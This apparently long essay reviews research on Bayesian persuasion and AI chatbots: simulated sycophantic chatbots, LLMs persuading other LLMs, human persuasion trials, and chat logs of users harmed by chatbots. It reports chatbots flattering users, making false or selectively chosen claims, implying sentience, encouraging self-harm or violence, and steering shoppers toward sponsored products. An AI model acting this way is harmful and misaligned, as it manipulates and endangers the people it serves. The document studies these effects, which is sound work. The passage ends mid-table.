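Another simulation tested whether agreement does more damage than invention alone, using a chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This chatbot caused fewer failures than the agreeable one at every rate above zero. If every reply is random, the user's belief wanders with no pull in either direction, and she reaches 99 percent confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds about 23 percent of the time. The agreeable chatbot causes more failures because its first few replies change the opinion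 she states next, which in turn changes its later replies.

In the second condition the agreeable chatbot may report only true facts, though it can choose which of the two to report. This lowered the failure rate, but failures still became more common as the agreement rate rose, and at an agreement rate of 0.1 they were still significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. When the user voices the false claim, a fully agreeable chatbot can truthfully support it unless both facts count against it. It therefore supports the claim 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an impartial chatbot. When she voices the truth, it supports the truth 84 percent of the time instead of 60. If she thinks the two claims equally likely, these effects cancel, and she hears support for the falsehood 40 percent of the time, as she would from an impartial chatbot. Once she is more than about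 71 percent sure of the falsehood, most of the true facts she hears support it, and her belief in it tends to keep rising. If the conversation could go on forever, about 15 percent of users would reach 99 percent confidence in the falsehood.

In the third and fourth conditions, the user knows that the chatbot may be agreeable and exactly how it picks agreeable replies, but she doesn't know its agreement rate. She starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and she learns about the rate and the claim together.

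| | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot may only select true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware user | Failures rise with the agreement rate, to 50 percent | Fewer failures than with invention, but still rising with the agreement rate |
| Aware user | Far fewer failures; above the impartial chatbot's level at agreement rates from 0.1 to 0.5, then falling from about 0.6 | Fewer failures than for unaware users; above the impartial chatbot's level at agreement rates from 0.2 upwards |

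Awareness reduced failures at every agreement rate. On average, users learned roughly how agreeable their chatbot was and discounted its replies accordingly. Users whose chatbot nearly always agreed stayed close to 50 percent, so they were seldom deceived but learned little, while those whose chatbot agreed less often moved towards the truth.

The chatbot that selected truths misled an aware user more often than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is harder to detect, and the figures above support this. A fully agreeable chatbot that invents facts agrees with the user every time, so she can recognize it within a few rounds. One that selects truths contradicts her 36 percent of the time when she is wrong and 16 percent when she is right, and an honest source might do the same over a short conversation.

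Knowing the rule helps her interpret the chatbot's replies. Suppose she knew that it was fully agreeable but never invented anything. If she voiced the claim and it replied with a supporting fact, she should multiply her odds on the claim by only 1.31 instead of 1.5, because it would probably have found such a fact whether or not the claim was true. If it replied with an opposing fact, she should divide her odds by 2.25, because it would have reported a supporting fact if it had seen one. Receivers in disclosure experiments often fail to make this kind of inference from silence.

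### The ceiling on misleading an aware user

Chandra and colleagues compare their result with the prosecutor's. He raises the conviction rate even though the judge knows his strategy, and the chatbot raises the rate of false certainty even though the user knows how it works. Both can do this using only true statements. But the prosecutor wants convictions, while the chatbot, as they note, isn't trying to convince the user of anything in particular. The false certainty is a side effect of its agreeing with whatever the user believes, which also pushed some simulated users quickly towards the truth. The baselines also differ, since the prosecutor is compared with no investigation, in which case the judge convicts nobody, and the chatbot with an impartial source, which would usually have led the user to the truth.

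The theory does, however, limit what any source can do to a user who understands it correctly. Suppose 198 such users each start at 50 percent confidence in a claim that is true for 99 of them and false for the other 99. If they reason correctly, those who reach 99 percent confidence must be right at least 99 times in 100. At most 99 of them can be right, so at most one user for whom the claim is false can reach that confidence. So whatever the source does, when a claim is false, it can bring a user to 99 percent confidence in it at most 1 time in 99.

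This is Parakhonyak and Sobolev's λ for a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.99. Even a sender who designed every reply solely to deceive the receiver could do no better, so a chatbot with no fixed aim can't either.

If a user doesn't know the chatbot's agreement rate, the ceiling applies to the average over all the rates she considers possible. A chatbot with one rate can exceed the ceiling if chatbots with other rates fall below it, but few can exceed it by much. For example, a failure rate of 5 percent could hold over at most a fifth of the range of agreement rates from 0 to 1.

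The simulations fit this limit. The impartial chatbot, which the unaware user correctly assumes is impartial, misleads her at most 1 time in 130. The fully agreeable chatbot that invents facts misleads an unaware user half the time, about 50 times the ceiling, but only because she is wrong about the source. Chandra and colleagues describe much lower rates for aware users, in some cases only slightly higher than with the impartial chatbot. They stress that small increases matter when a product has a billion users, since 0.1 percent of a billion is a million people.

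So the title is accurate, but most of the harm the paper reports comes from the user's mistaken beliefs about her source. Chandra and colleagues advise developers and policymakers not to blame delusional spirals on insufficient vigilance, because even ideal reasoners suffer them. Yet anyone who is 99 percent sure of many things should expect to be wrong about one in a hundred of them, whatever her sources. An aware user can't be pushed above that error rate on average, and awareness is a large part of vigilance.

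The ceiling is low partly because 99 percent is a demanding threshold. It rises to 1 in 9 for a user who would act at 90 percent confidence, and to 1 in 3 for one who would act at 75 percent. The ceiling also assumes that the user knows how the source chooses its replies. Real chatbots do more than choose which facts to present. In the conversations studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), they sometimes dismissed contrary evidence that users raised.

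*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar mechanism. Its chatbot chooses examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of drawing them from the world. A user who treats them as ordinary evidence becomes more confident with each one, though she learns nothing new about reality. This user, too, reasons correctly, and her only mistake is her assumption about how the chatbot chooses examples.

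### Language models as prosecutor and judge

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot is a short program that chooses between two headlines. Several other groups have tested whether actual language models, which have to choose evidence and put it into words, can carry out the sender's strategy. In most of these tests, another language model plays the receiver.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, had models play both sides of three standard games: the prosecutor and judge with a prior of 0.3, the police and drivers, and a professor recommending students to an employer. The messages are whole texts, such as a recommendation letter, so there are too many possible signals to list. The paper therefore treats each side's strategy as a set of instructions, such as what tone to use in the letter or how much detail to give. A program starts with a few instructions for each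 side, scores them against one another, asks a language model to write better ones, and repeats until it finds no improvement for either side.

Li and colleagues supply commitment by copying the instructions that shape the sender's messages into the receiver's instructions. This gives the model playing the judge information about how the prosecutor writes, as the theory requires. The prosecutor's task is simpler than in the original game, though, because they found it hard to have a model design an investigation. Instead, he selects from existing evidence.

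When each message had to be one of two types, such as "recommend" or "don't recommend", the models came close to the theoretical solution. After about ten rounds of improvement, neither side could gain much by changing its strategy. The senders learned to describe guilty defendants and strong students accurately every time, and to misdescribe some innocent defendants and weak students. The models did slightly worse when they could write free text.

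Li and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. Dropping the rule that penalised recommendations the receiver would not want to follow changed the results most. Dropping the commitment step had little effect on how often the sender lied, although in theory a prosecutor who can't commit gets no convictions. They suggest that a sender who plays repeatedly develops a reputation that takes the place of commitment. The program also keeps adjusting the receiver to the sender's current behaviour, so the receiver could learn how far to trust the sender without being told his instructions.

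The sender's training for honesty also affected its reports. The rate of honest reports rose, fell and rose again during the search. These swings disappeared with a version of the Llama model that had not been trained to behave well, but the sender no longer always reported the good cases honestly.

In a longer version, the same two players met for several rounds and the receiver remembered the earlier ones. The sender at first leaned towards honesty, then found that it benefited from deception but that too much led the receiver to retaliate. It settled on a fairly low rate of deception. Li and colleagues compare this to bargaining.

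Lin and colleagues, whose theory of bargaining over signals developed that idea, instead used language models to check their theory. They gave several models strategic problems with known answers and kept the two that solved them reliably, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They then asked these two to work out what a sender and a receiver would do in the bargaining game, and reported that the answers supported their theory. This tests whether the theory's predictions follow from its assumptions, but it is not evidence that people, or chatbots in use, would bargain this way.

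### A sender who announces his own odds of lying

Few advisers can give a listener direct knowledge of the instructions they follow. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to do without prior commitment by having the sender describe his signal in the message itself. A seller might say that if the car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80 percent chance that he will lie and a 20 percent chance that he will admit it. He then describes the car and explains why, given those odds, she should buy.

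The sender in this design knows the state, and nothing holds him to the odds he announces. If a seller says he passes off four in nine faulty cars as sound, the used-car buyer from the earlier example will buy as long as she believes him. But a seller who calls every car sound could announce the same odds, so the announcement is cheap talk, and a fully rational buyer would ignore it unless something else made it believable.

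Language models gave it a lot of weight. He and colleagues took 100 scenarios from a collection of persuasive dialogues and gave each one two possible states, with payoffs for accepting and rejecting. Eight models played the sender and five the receiver. The sender either announced its odds with explicit calculations or put the same reasoning into everyday language. The two baselines were a simple attempt at persuasion and one that used emotional appeals and similar rhetoric. The table shows how often receivers accepted when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the sender.

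| Sender's method | Accepted, payoffs given as numbers | Accepted, payoffs left to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Announced odds, with calculations | 98 percent | 87 percent |
| Announced odds, in everyday language | 83 percent | 96 percent |
| Simple persuasion | 58 percent | 84 percent |
| Rhetoric | 56 percent | 86 percent |

The baselines depended heavily on the scenarios. Simple persuasion worked 42 percent of the time on the first 100 cases but 21 percent on 1,000 further cases, which used numerical payoffs and receivers who had been taught the idea of Bayesian persuasion. Announcing the odds with calculations worked 98 percent of the time on the larger set, almost the same as on the first 100.

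Teaching the receivers about Bayesian persuasion made them warier of ordinary persuasion but not of Bayesian persuasion itself. When payoffs were numerical, taught receivers accepted DeepSeek-V3.1's simple appeals 42 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for untaught receivers. The calculated messages gave them the kind of signal they knew to look for and update on, and they accepted these 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for untaught receivers.

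He and colleagues tested whether receivers were following the reasoning or were just swayed by the mere presence of arithmetic. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and receiver, left the payoffs to be inferred, and compared correct calculations with wrong ones and with calculations of the same form that were irrelevant to the decision.

| Calculations in the message | Accepted, receiver taught the theory | Accepted, receiver not taught |
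|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 percent | 55 percent |
| Irrelevant | 75 percent | 47 percent |
| Wrong | 56 percent | 26 percent |

Receivers often noticed wrong sums, but they accepted irrelevant ones nearly as often as correct ones. He et al. conclude that the method's advantage comes more from looking authoritative than from correct Bayesian reasoning, although they attribute the gains to genuine reasoning in their abstract. The table supports the first, more cautious conclusion.

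He and colleagues also varied how much the receiver could lose. When they tripled the loss, the calculated messages' success rate fell from 96 to 31 percent, so receivers were weighing the stakes. The everyday version's success rate fell only from 58 to 50 percent. They read this as a sign that natural language makes receivers update strongly. But a receiver whose choice hardly changes when its possible loss triples may be responding to the story rather than the odds.

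He et al. trained a small sender, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, on about 1,700 successful persuasion attempts by DeepSeek-V3.1. Its success rate with calculated messages and numerical payoffs rose from 51 to 95 percent. As receivers, small models were easy to persuade, whatever the quality of the argument.

The human evidence in this study is slight. Twenty-five AI researchers compared pairs of messages without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred the ones with announced odds 63 percent of the time. They found the everyday version more moving and fluent, and the calculated version more credible. They also described "a sense of authority", even when they hadn't fully checked the calculations. The study didn't measure whether the messages changed the researchers' own decisions.

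### Moving a model's opinion

In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, the receiver either accepts or refuses. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) measured smaller changes of mind. It took controversial claims from four collections of human arguments, including debate websites and a forum where people invite others to change their views. The receiver, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, rated each claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). A sender then argued for the claim, in one message or over three rounds, and the receiver rated it again. Cheng and You tested seven senders on 475 claims.

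| Sender | Average gain, one message | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Stronger models persuaded more, and every model gained far more over three rounds than from a single message. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so current systems may achieve larger gains.

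Cheng and You interpret the results through Bayesian persuasion, and two observations fit it. Gains were generally larger when the receiver already had medium or high confidence in the claim, where a modest change of belief can change a decision. The stronger senders also varied their messages more from round to round. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the senders released information strategically, though the study measured only how similar the messages were in meaning.

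But the sender does not publicly commit to a signal, and the receiver sees only the arguments. The size of the gains is also a problem. If a rational receiver's belief can't rise on average, and its opinion moves in even steps with its belief, then rounding to the nearest step could produce an average gain of at most 1 point on this scale. DeepSeek-R1's gain was 1.27. Either the receiver started out too doubtful of these claims, or the arguments moved it more than the evidence justified.

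Other work makes the second explanation plausible. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes one kind of sycophancy as a lapse in epistemic vigilance, in which a model moves towards a user's stated belief more than that belief warrants as evidence. With such a model as the receiver, any persistent sender will look persuasive.

The choice of receiver mattered as much as the choice of sender. Given the same single-message arguments from DeepSeek-R1, the Llama receiver moved by 0.23 points on average, a Qwen model by 0.71 and a Mistral model by 1.48. The gap between the weakest and strongest results in the table is smaller than the gap between DeepSeek-R1's results with two different receivers. We can't tell from any of these receivers how far a person would move.

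Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts and judge the Llama receiver's changes of opinion. They found that its opinions generally moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount, but this doesn't show that the reviewers would have changed their own minds by as much.

The study also trained a small sender, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, by rewarding it whenever the receiver moved in its favour. Over three rounds, the sender's average gain against the receiver it had trained on rose from 0.21 to 0.38, still well below DeepSeek-R1's. Most of its gains against the Qwen and Mistral receivers also rose, so what it learned was not limited to one model's weak points. To make a chatbot more persuasive, a developer would need only a model to train it against and a score to reward.

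### Wording as a second channel

The prosecutor in the original theory chooses only the evidence, but real senders also choose their words. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds this choice to the theory. The sender first picks a framing, such as a slogan, that does not depend on the state. The framing determines the receiver's prior, in a way that need not follow Bayes' rule. The receiver then uses Bayes' rule to update that prior on the signal, as in the original theory.

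A small change of wording can matter a great deal if the signal is already fixed. In their example, the prior probability of guilt is 0.33 and the judge convicts at 0.5. The prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones (the printed example swaps the two groups, but the numbers fit this version). At a prior of 0.33, his recommendation raises the judge's belief to just under 0.5, so she convicts nobody. If his choice of words raises her prior to one-third, she convicts about 66 percent of defendants.

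A judge with an accurate prior can't do worse on average by listening to the prosecutor, but she loses that protection if his wording shifts her prior. For example, if 30 of 100 defendants are guilty but his wording leads her to expect more, he can design the investigation that works best for him given her mistaken prior.

| Judge's prior after his choice of words | Innocent people convicted | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts |
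|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.35 | 38 | 68 | 62 |
| 0.40 | 47 | 77 | 53 |
| 0.50 | 70 | 100 | 30 |

She updates correctly on the evidence in every row, and her mistakes come from her prior. She would have got 70 verdicts right by ignoring the prosecutor.

Dütting and colleagues show that finding the best wording for a fixed signal is hard. The sender's payoff usually jumps as the prior changes, as in their courtroom example, so a tiny error in predicting the effect of a phrase can leave him with no payoff. If he can choose the wording and the signal together, his best payoff changes smoothly with the prior, and a slightly wrong prediction lowers his payoff only a little as long as he leaves a small margin. They also give a reasonably fast method for finding a nearly optimal combination of wording and signal.

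A sender still has to predict how a phrase will change someone's beliefs, and one proposal is to use a language model for this. The test case is an invented outdoor clothing brand that wants to sell to customers who care mainly about style. Its products are either chic or functional, and either durable or not. The brand frames its whole range with a slogan and a description, and signals through discounts, which can depend on the kind of product. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 read a real outdoor company's slogan and description, and estimated what such customers would believe about the products.

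To check the estimates, Dütting and colleagues gave 55 people the same text and asked them to judge, from the customers' point of view, which product type in each pair was more likely. They used a standard statistical model to turn the answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human ones. Claude's estimates had the four types in the same order but with different probabilities. The brand's expected payoff was much the same whichever estimates they used.

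Each model then rewrote the text repeatedly. After each version, one model estimated the customers' beliefs, another scored the text for accuracy, and a program worked out the best discounts. The writing model received the results as feedback. Both writing models improved on the company's original text by this measure. Claude changed its text more between versions and ended with the higher score.

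The people in this study judged only the original text. Dütting and colleagues evaluated the rewritten slogans using GPT-5.2's predictions of what customers would believe, and no customer read them or decided whether to buy. The check with people supports one part of the method, the use of a model to predict how a group will read advertising copy. But it covered only one text and averaged beliefs over the group, whereas a chatbot would have to predict how the one person it was talking to would read a text.

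## Trials and records of people talking with persuasive AI

Other researchers have tested persuasive chatbots on thousands of real people instead of simulated receivers. In most of these trials, a participant rates her agreement with a statement, usually a political one, on a scale from 0 to 100. She then chats with a system that the researchers have told to persuade her, and rates the statement again. Many trials include a comparison group that chats about something neutral or doesn't chat at all, so the researchers can subtract any change that the persuasion didn't cause.

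### What personal data adds

In theory, knowing the receiver can help a sender a great deal. For example, a prosecutor who learns how sure each judge must be to convict can more than double the number of convictions. In trials of persuasive chatbots, personal information about the people they talk to has helped much less.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing.

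When GPT-4 had facts about a participant, the odds that she ended up closer to her opponent's view were 81 percent higher than when she faced a human who lacked those facts. When GPT-4 also lacked them, the odds were 22 percent higher than with the human, a difference that chance could easily explain. Having the facts did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

The effect of the facts is the difference between GPT-4's results with them and without them. The original paper reported that this difference was significant, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. They now estimate that the facts raised the odds by 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher. With only 150 debates in each group, the trial was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

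*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covers 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting rating and her written reasons for it. The other two used training data that also included nine facts about her, such as age and party, to train either the persuading model itself or a second model that picked the most promising of several draft replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

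This is stronger evidence than Salvi and colleagues' debates, partly because of its size and partly because the sender knew more about the receiver's beliefs. A starting rating with reasons reveals much more about those beliefs than age and education do, but it still helped very little.

There are several possible reasons. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to personal attributes, even when the model was given more of them. It suggests that the best case for a policy may be much the same for everybody, or that GPT-4 may misjudge what small demographic groups think. Conversation probably also narrows the gap between chatbots with and without prior information about a person, because either can learn her objections as she types them. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations averaged seven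 turns, so their trials measure what prior information adds to what the person reveals anyway.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites an experiment in which messages written from a personal profile were more persuasive than generic ones, even when readers knew the messages were tailored.

### Many claims, some of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims mattered much more than personal data. They gave the models eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's morals. The most effective set told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

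Hackenburg and colleagues also had a language model check 466,769 of these claims, and professional fact-checkers confirmed that its ratings were reliable. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to use information and 78 percent when it was told to do something else. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

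The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to use invented information didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

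A later series of trials compared AI with professional persuaders, competitive debaters and randomly chosen members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The persuaders from the public could win only a £10 bonus, but the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters researched their topics in advance.

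| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The estimate of AI's lead over the coached debaters comes only from their study, while the other leads come from pooled results. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first four rows had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

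The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent.

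Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Sperber and colleagues describe how people check claims against what they already believe, but few people know enough about ten policy questions to check 37 claims this way in 15 minutes.

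The chatbots in these trials persuaded people differently from the prosecutor, by telling them a great deal. The prosecutor needs only two messages, and his power comes from what he chooses not to find out.

### Months later, and with money at stake

In the 2025 trials, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September, five to ten months after the conversations in the 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants, and 2,782 rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

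A sender who needs only one decision can succeed even if the change in belief doesn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues' final experiment gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers' conversations nor Claude's had a detectable effect on what they gave.

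Other trials with real choices have had less uniform results. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They could discuss it with ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody, and neither kind of discussion changed the split. This may be because the stakes were higher than £1 or because the partner's role was to advise. With roughly 150 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest effect.

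*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that steered shoppers towards sponsored products, with 2,012 participants and five leading models. It reports that the steering was highly effective and that most shoppers didn't notice it. Even after the researchers told them about the steering, the vast majority kept the book they had chosen.

People can change their opinions without changing their decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI assistant argued against experts' recommendations in a fictional scenario about which the 407 participants had no earlier opinions. The cues that changed how persuasive the assistant was had no detectable effect on how much participants relied on it.

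### Telling people what the system is for

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether such a notice weakens persuasion (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its purpose.

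| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned nothing new from the label, since 98 or 99 percent of every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) similarly reports that the model's supposed country of origin made no difference to how persuasive it was. But participants who had read the instructions, and so knew the AI's purpose, argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

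Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning worked about as well as one that also disclosed which side the chatbot would take. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants first read a short paragraph saying that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. This cut the change in opinion by 46 percent, or by 48 percent when they included a group that was also told the chatbot's side. Knowing the side made no significant difference, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points. A general warning also has the practical advantage of not relying on the chatbot's owner to state his purpose honestly.

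The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. The trials don't show whether people became better at telling strong arguments from weak ones or simply discounted everything the chatbot told them, a question Orchinik and Rand leave to later work. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

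Telling the judge that the prosecutor wants convictions would change nothing, because she has already allowed for it. Most participants evidently hadn't allowed for the chatbot's aim, or the warning would have had little effect. If they had reasoned perfectly and known from the start that the chatbot would argue one side whatever the facts, their opinions wouldn't have moved towards that side on average across a balanced set of issues. Opinions on policy mix beliefs with values, so this standard is only rough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which earlier participants had moved a lot, so part of the remaining 6.3 points may be a fair response to good arguments that people hadn't heard before.

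### What would test the theory directly

These trials show that chatbots can change minds, but they don't test Bayesian persuasion. The sender in the theory reports truthfully, while about a fifth of the claims in the 2025 trials were inaccurate. He also announces his signal, the rule that determines what he reports, and no chatbot did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice came closest, but a reader who knows that a chatbot was instructed to argue for a policy with facts still doesn't know how likely she would be to see the same facts if the policy were bad, so she can't work out how much they should change her beliefs.

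Another difference is that the trials measure agreement, while the theory predicts an action, which changes when a belief crosses a threshold. A ten-point shift on an agreement scale may or may not change someone's vote. The chatbot also can't determine a person's threshold from their demographics or starting rating.

A direct test would need a question with a checkable answer and a decision that earns or loses the participant money depending on that answer. She might decide whether to buy a car that a mechanic has already examined. The researchers would ask how likely she thinks the car is to be sound (her prior) and offer her real choices to measure how sure she would need to be to buy it (her threshold). The chatbot would choose what to show her from a fixed file of true reports, following a rule that she could read beforehand. In a random half of the conversations, the chatbot would also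 be given her prior and threshold.

Suppose everyone in such a trial has a prior of 0.3, and half the participants buy once their belief reaches 0.5 and the other half once it reaches 0.75. The theory predicts that a system that knows each person's threshold will make 50 sales per 100 people and one that doesn't will make 40, as with the lenient and strict judges. With about 390 people in each group, researchers would have a four in five chance of detecting that gap. The buyers who need less convincing should also make worse decisions when the system knows their threshold. Adding a group who can't read the system's rule would show how much knowing the rule protects people.

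*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) measures beliefs after each turn of a conversation, and some of its participants discuss a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The donation and shopping trials measure choices with real consequences. None of the trials described here combines these features with a known selection rule and a measured threshold.

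### Nineteen people who lost touch with reality

Trials can't deliberately expose people to serious harm, so evidence about the worst outcomes comes from records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, or whose families did. About half of the users came to believe in scientific theories they had invented, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

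The research team, which included a psychiatrist, read the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do in a message. They then used a version of Google's Gemini 3 to apply the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority of three human raters 78 percent of the time. The percentages below are therefore approximate, though two researchers checked every message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

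| Behaviour | How often |
|---|---|
| User's message showed delusional thinking | 15.5 percent of user messages |
| Chatbot gave the user or her ideas grand significance | 37.5 percent of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restated what the user had said to show that it understood | 36.3 percent of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implied that it was sentient | 21.2 percent of chatbot messages |
| User expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm | 69 messages |
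| User expressed thoughts of violence against others | 82 messages |

The paper puts sycophancy, counting all forms of flattery and agreement, at more than 70 percent of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80 percent in another. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17 percent of cases and a third.

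Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. When a user expressed it, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages.

Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot could deepen a false belief by choosing true facts that supported it. By contrast, the chatbots in the logs often made false claims about themselves and about the importance of users' ideas, so anyone checking whether they were competent and honest would have had many false statements to find.

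The logs aren't enough to establish that the chatbots caused the delusions. The researchers recruited people because they had come to harm, many of them through a support group, and left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. They had no comparison group, so if the same chatbots flatter everyone in 70 percent of their messages, finding that rate among these users doesn't help explain why they became deluded. Some users may have been unwell already and drawn the chatbot into their beliefs. The link between romance and long conversations could arise because lonely people both talk for longer and look for affection. It is also impossible to tell from 19 volunteers how common such cases are.

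The paper recommends that AI companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, along with borderline cases in which worrying use led to no reported harm. Those cases would partly supply the missing comparison.

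## Whether an AI adviser meets the conditions of the theory

The prosecutor wants convictions, has committed to an investigation that the judge can see, knows her prior and her threshold for convicting, and controls the evidence that reaches her. People now ask chatbots which flight to book and which drug to take. How well the theory describes those conversations depends on how many of these conditions hold for the chatbot or the company that runs it.

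### Who wants a particular action

Advertisers plainly meet the theory's conditions. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them by October, and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. Businesses can also send OpenAI data on whether people did what an ad encouraged, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*.

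OpenAI says that it labels the ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let them influence those answers. When it announced the plan in January, Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* pointed out that nobody had independently verified these claims. If they are true, the advertiser is the sender of the ad but not of the answer next to it. That distinction matters less for the Sponsored Agents that OpenAI is testing, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced in September. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors, and that agent is in much the same position as the used-car seller who chooses the garage.

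Researchers at Mount Sinai and Harvard tested what happens when a model does read an ad before answering. They gave 12 models 33 medical cases, some with a clearly labelled drug ad placed just before the case. In the main experiment, the models chose the advertised drug 35 percent of the time without the ad and 47.6 percent of the time with it. So roughly a quarter of the recommendations for that drug depended on the ad. Portfolio's *Észrevétlenül terelhetik a reklámok az AI gyógyszerajánlásait* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results by model, including these:

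| Model | Chose the drug without the ad | With the ad | Shift in points (95 percent interval) |
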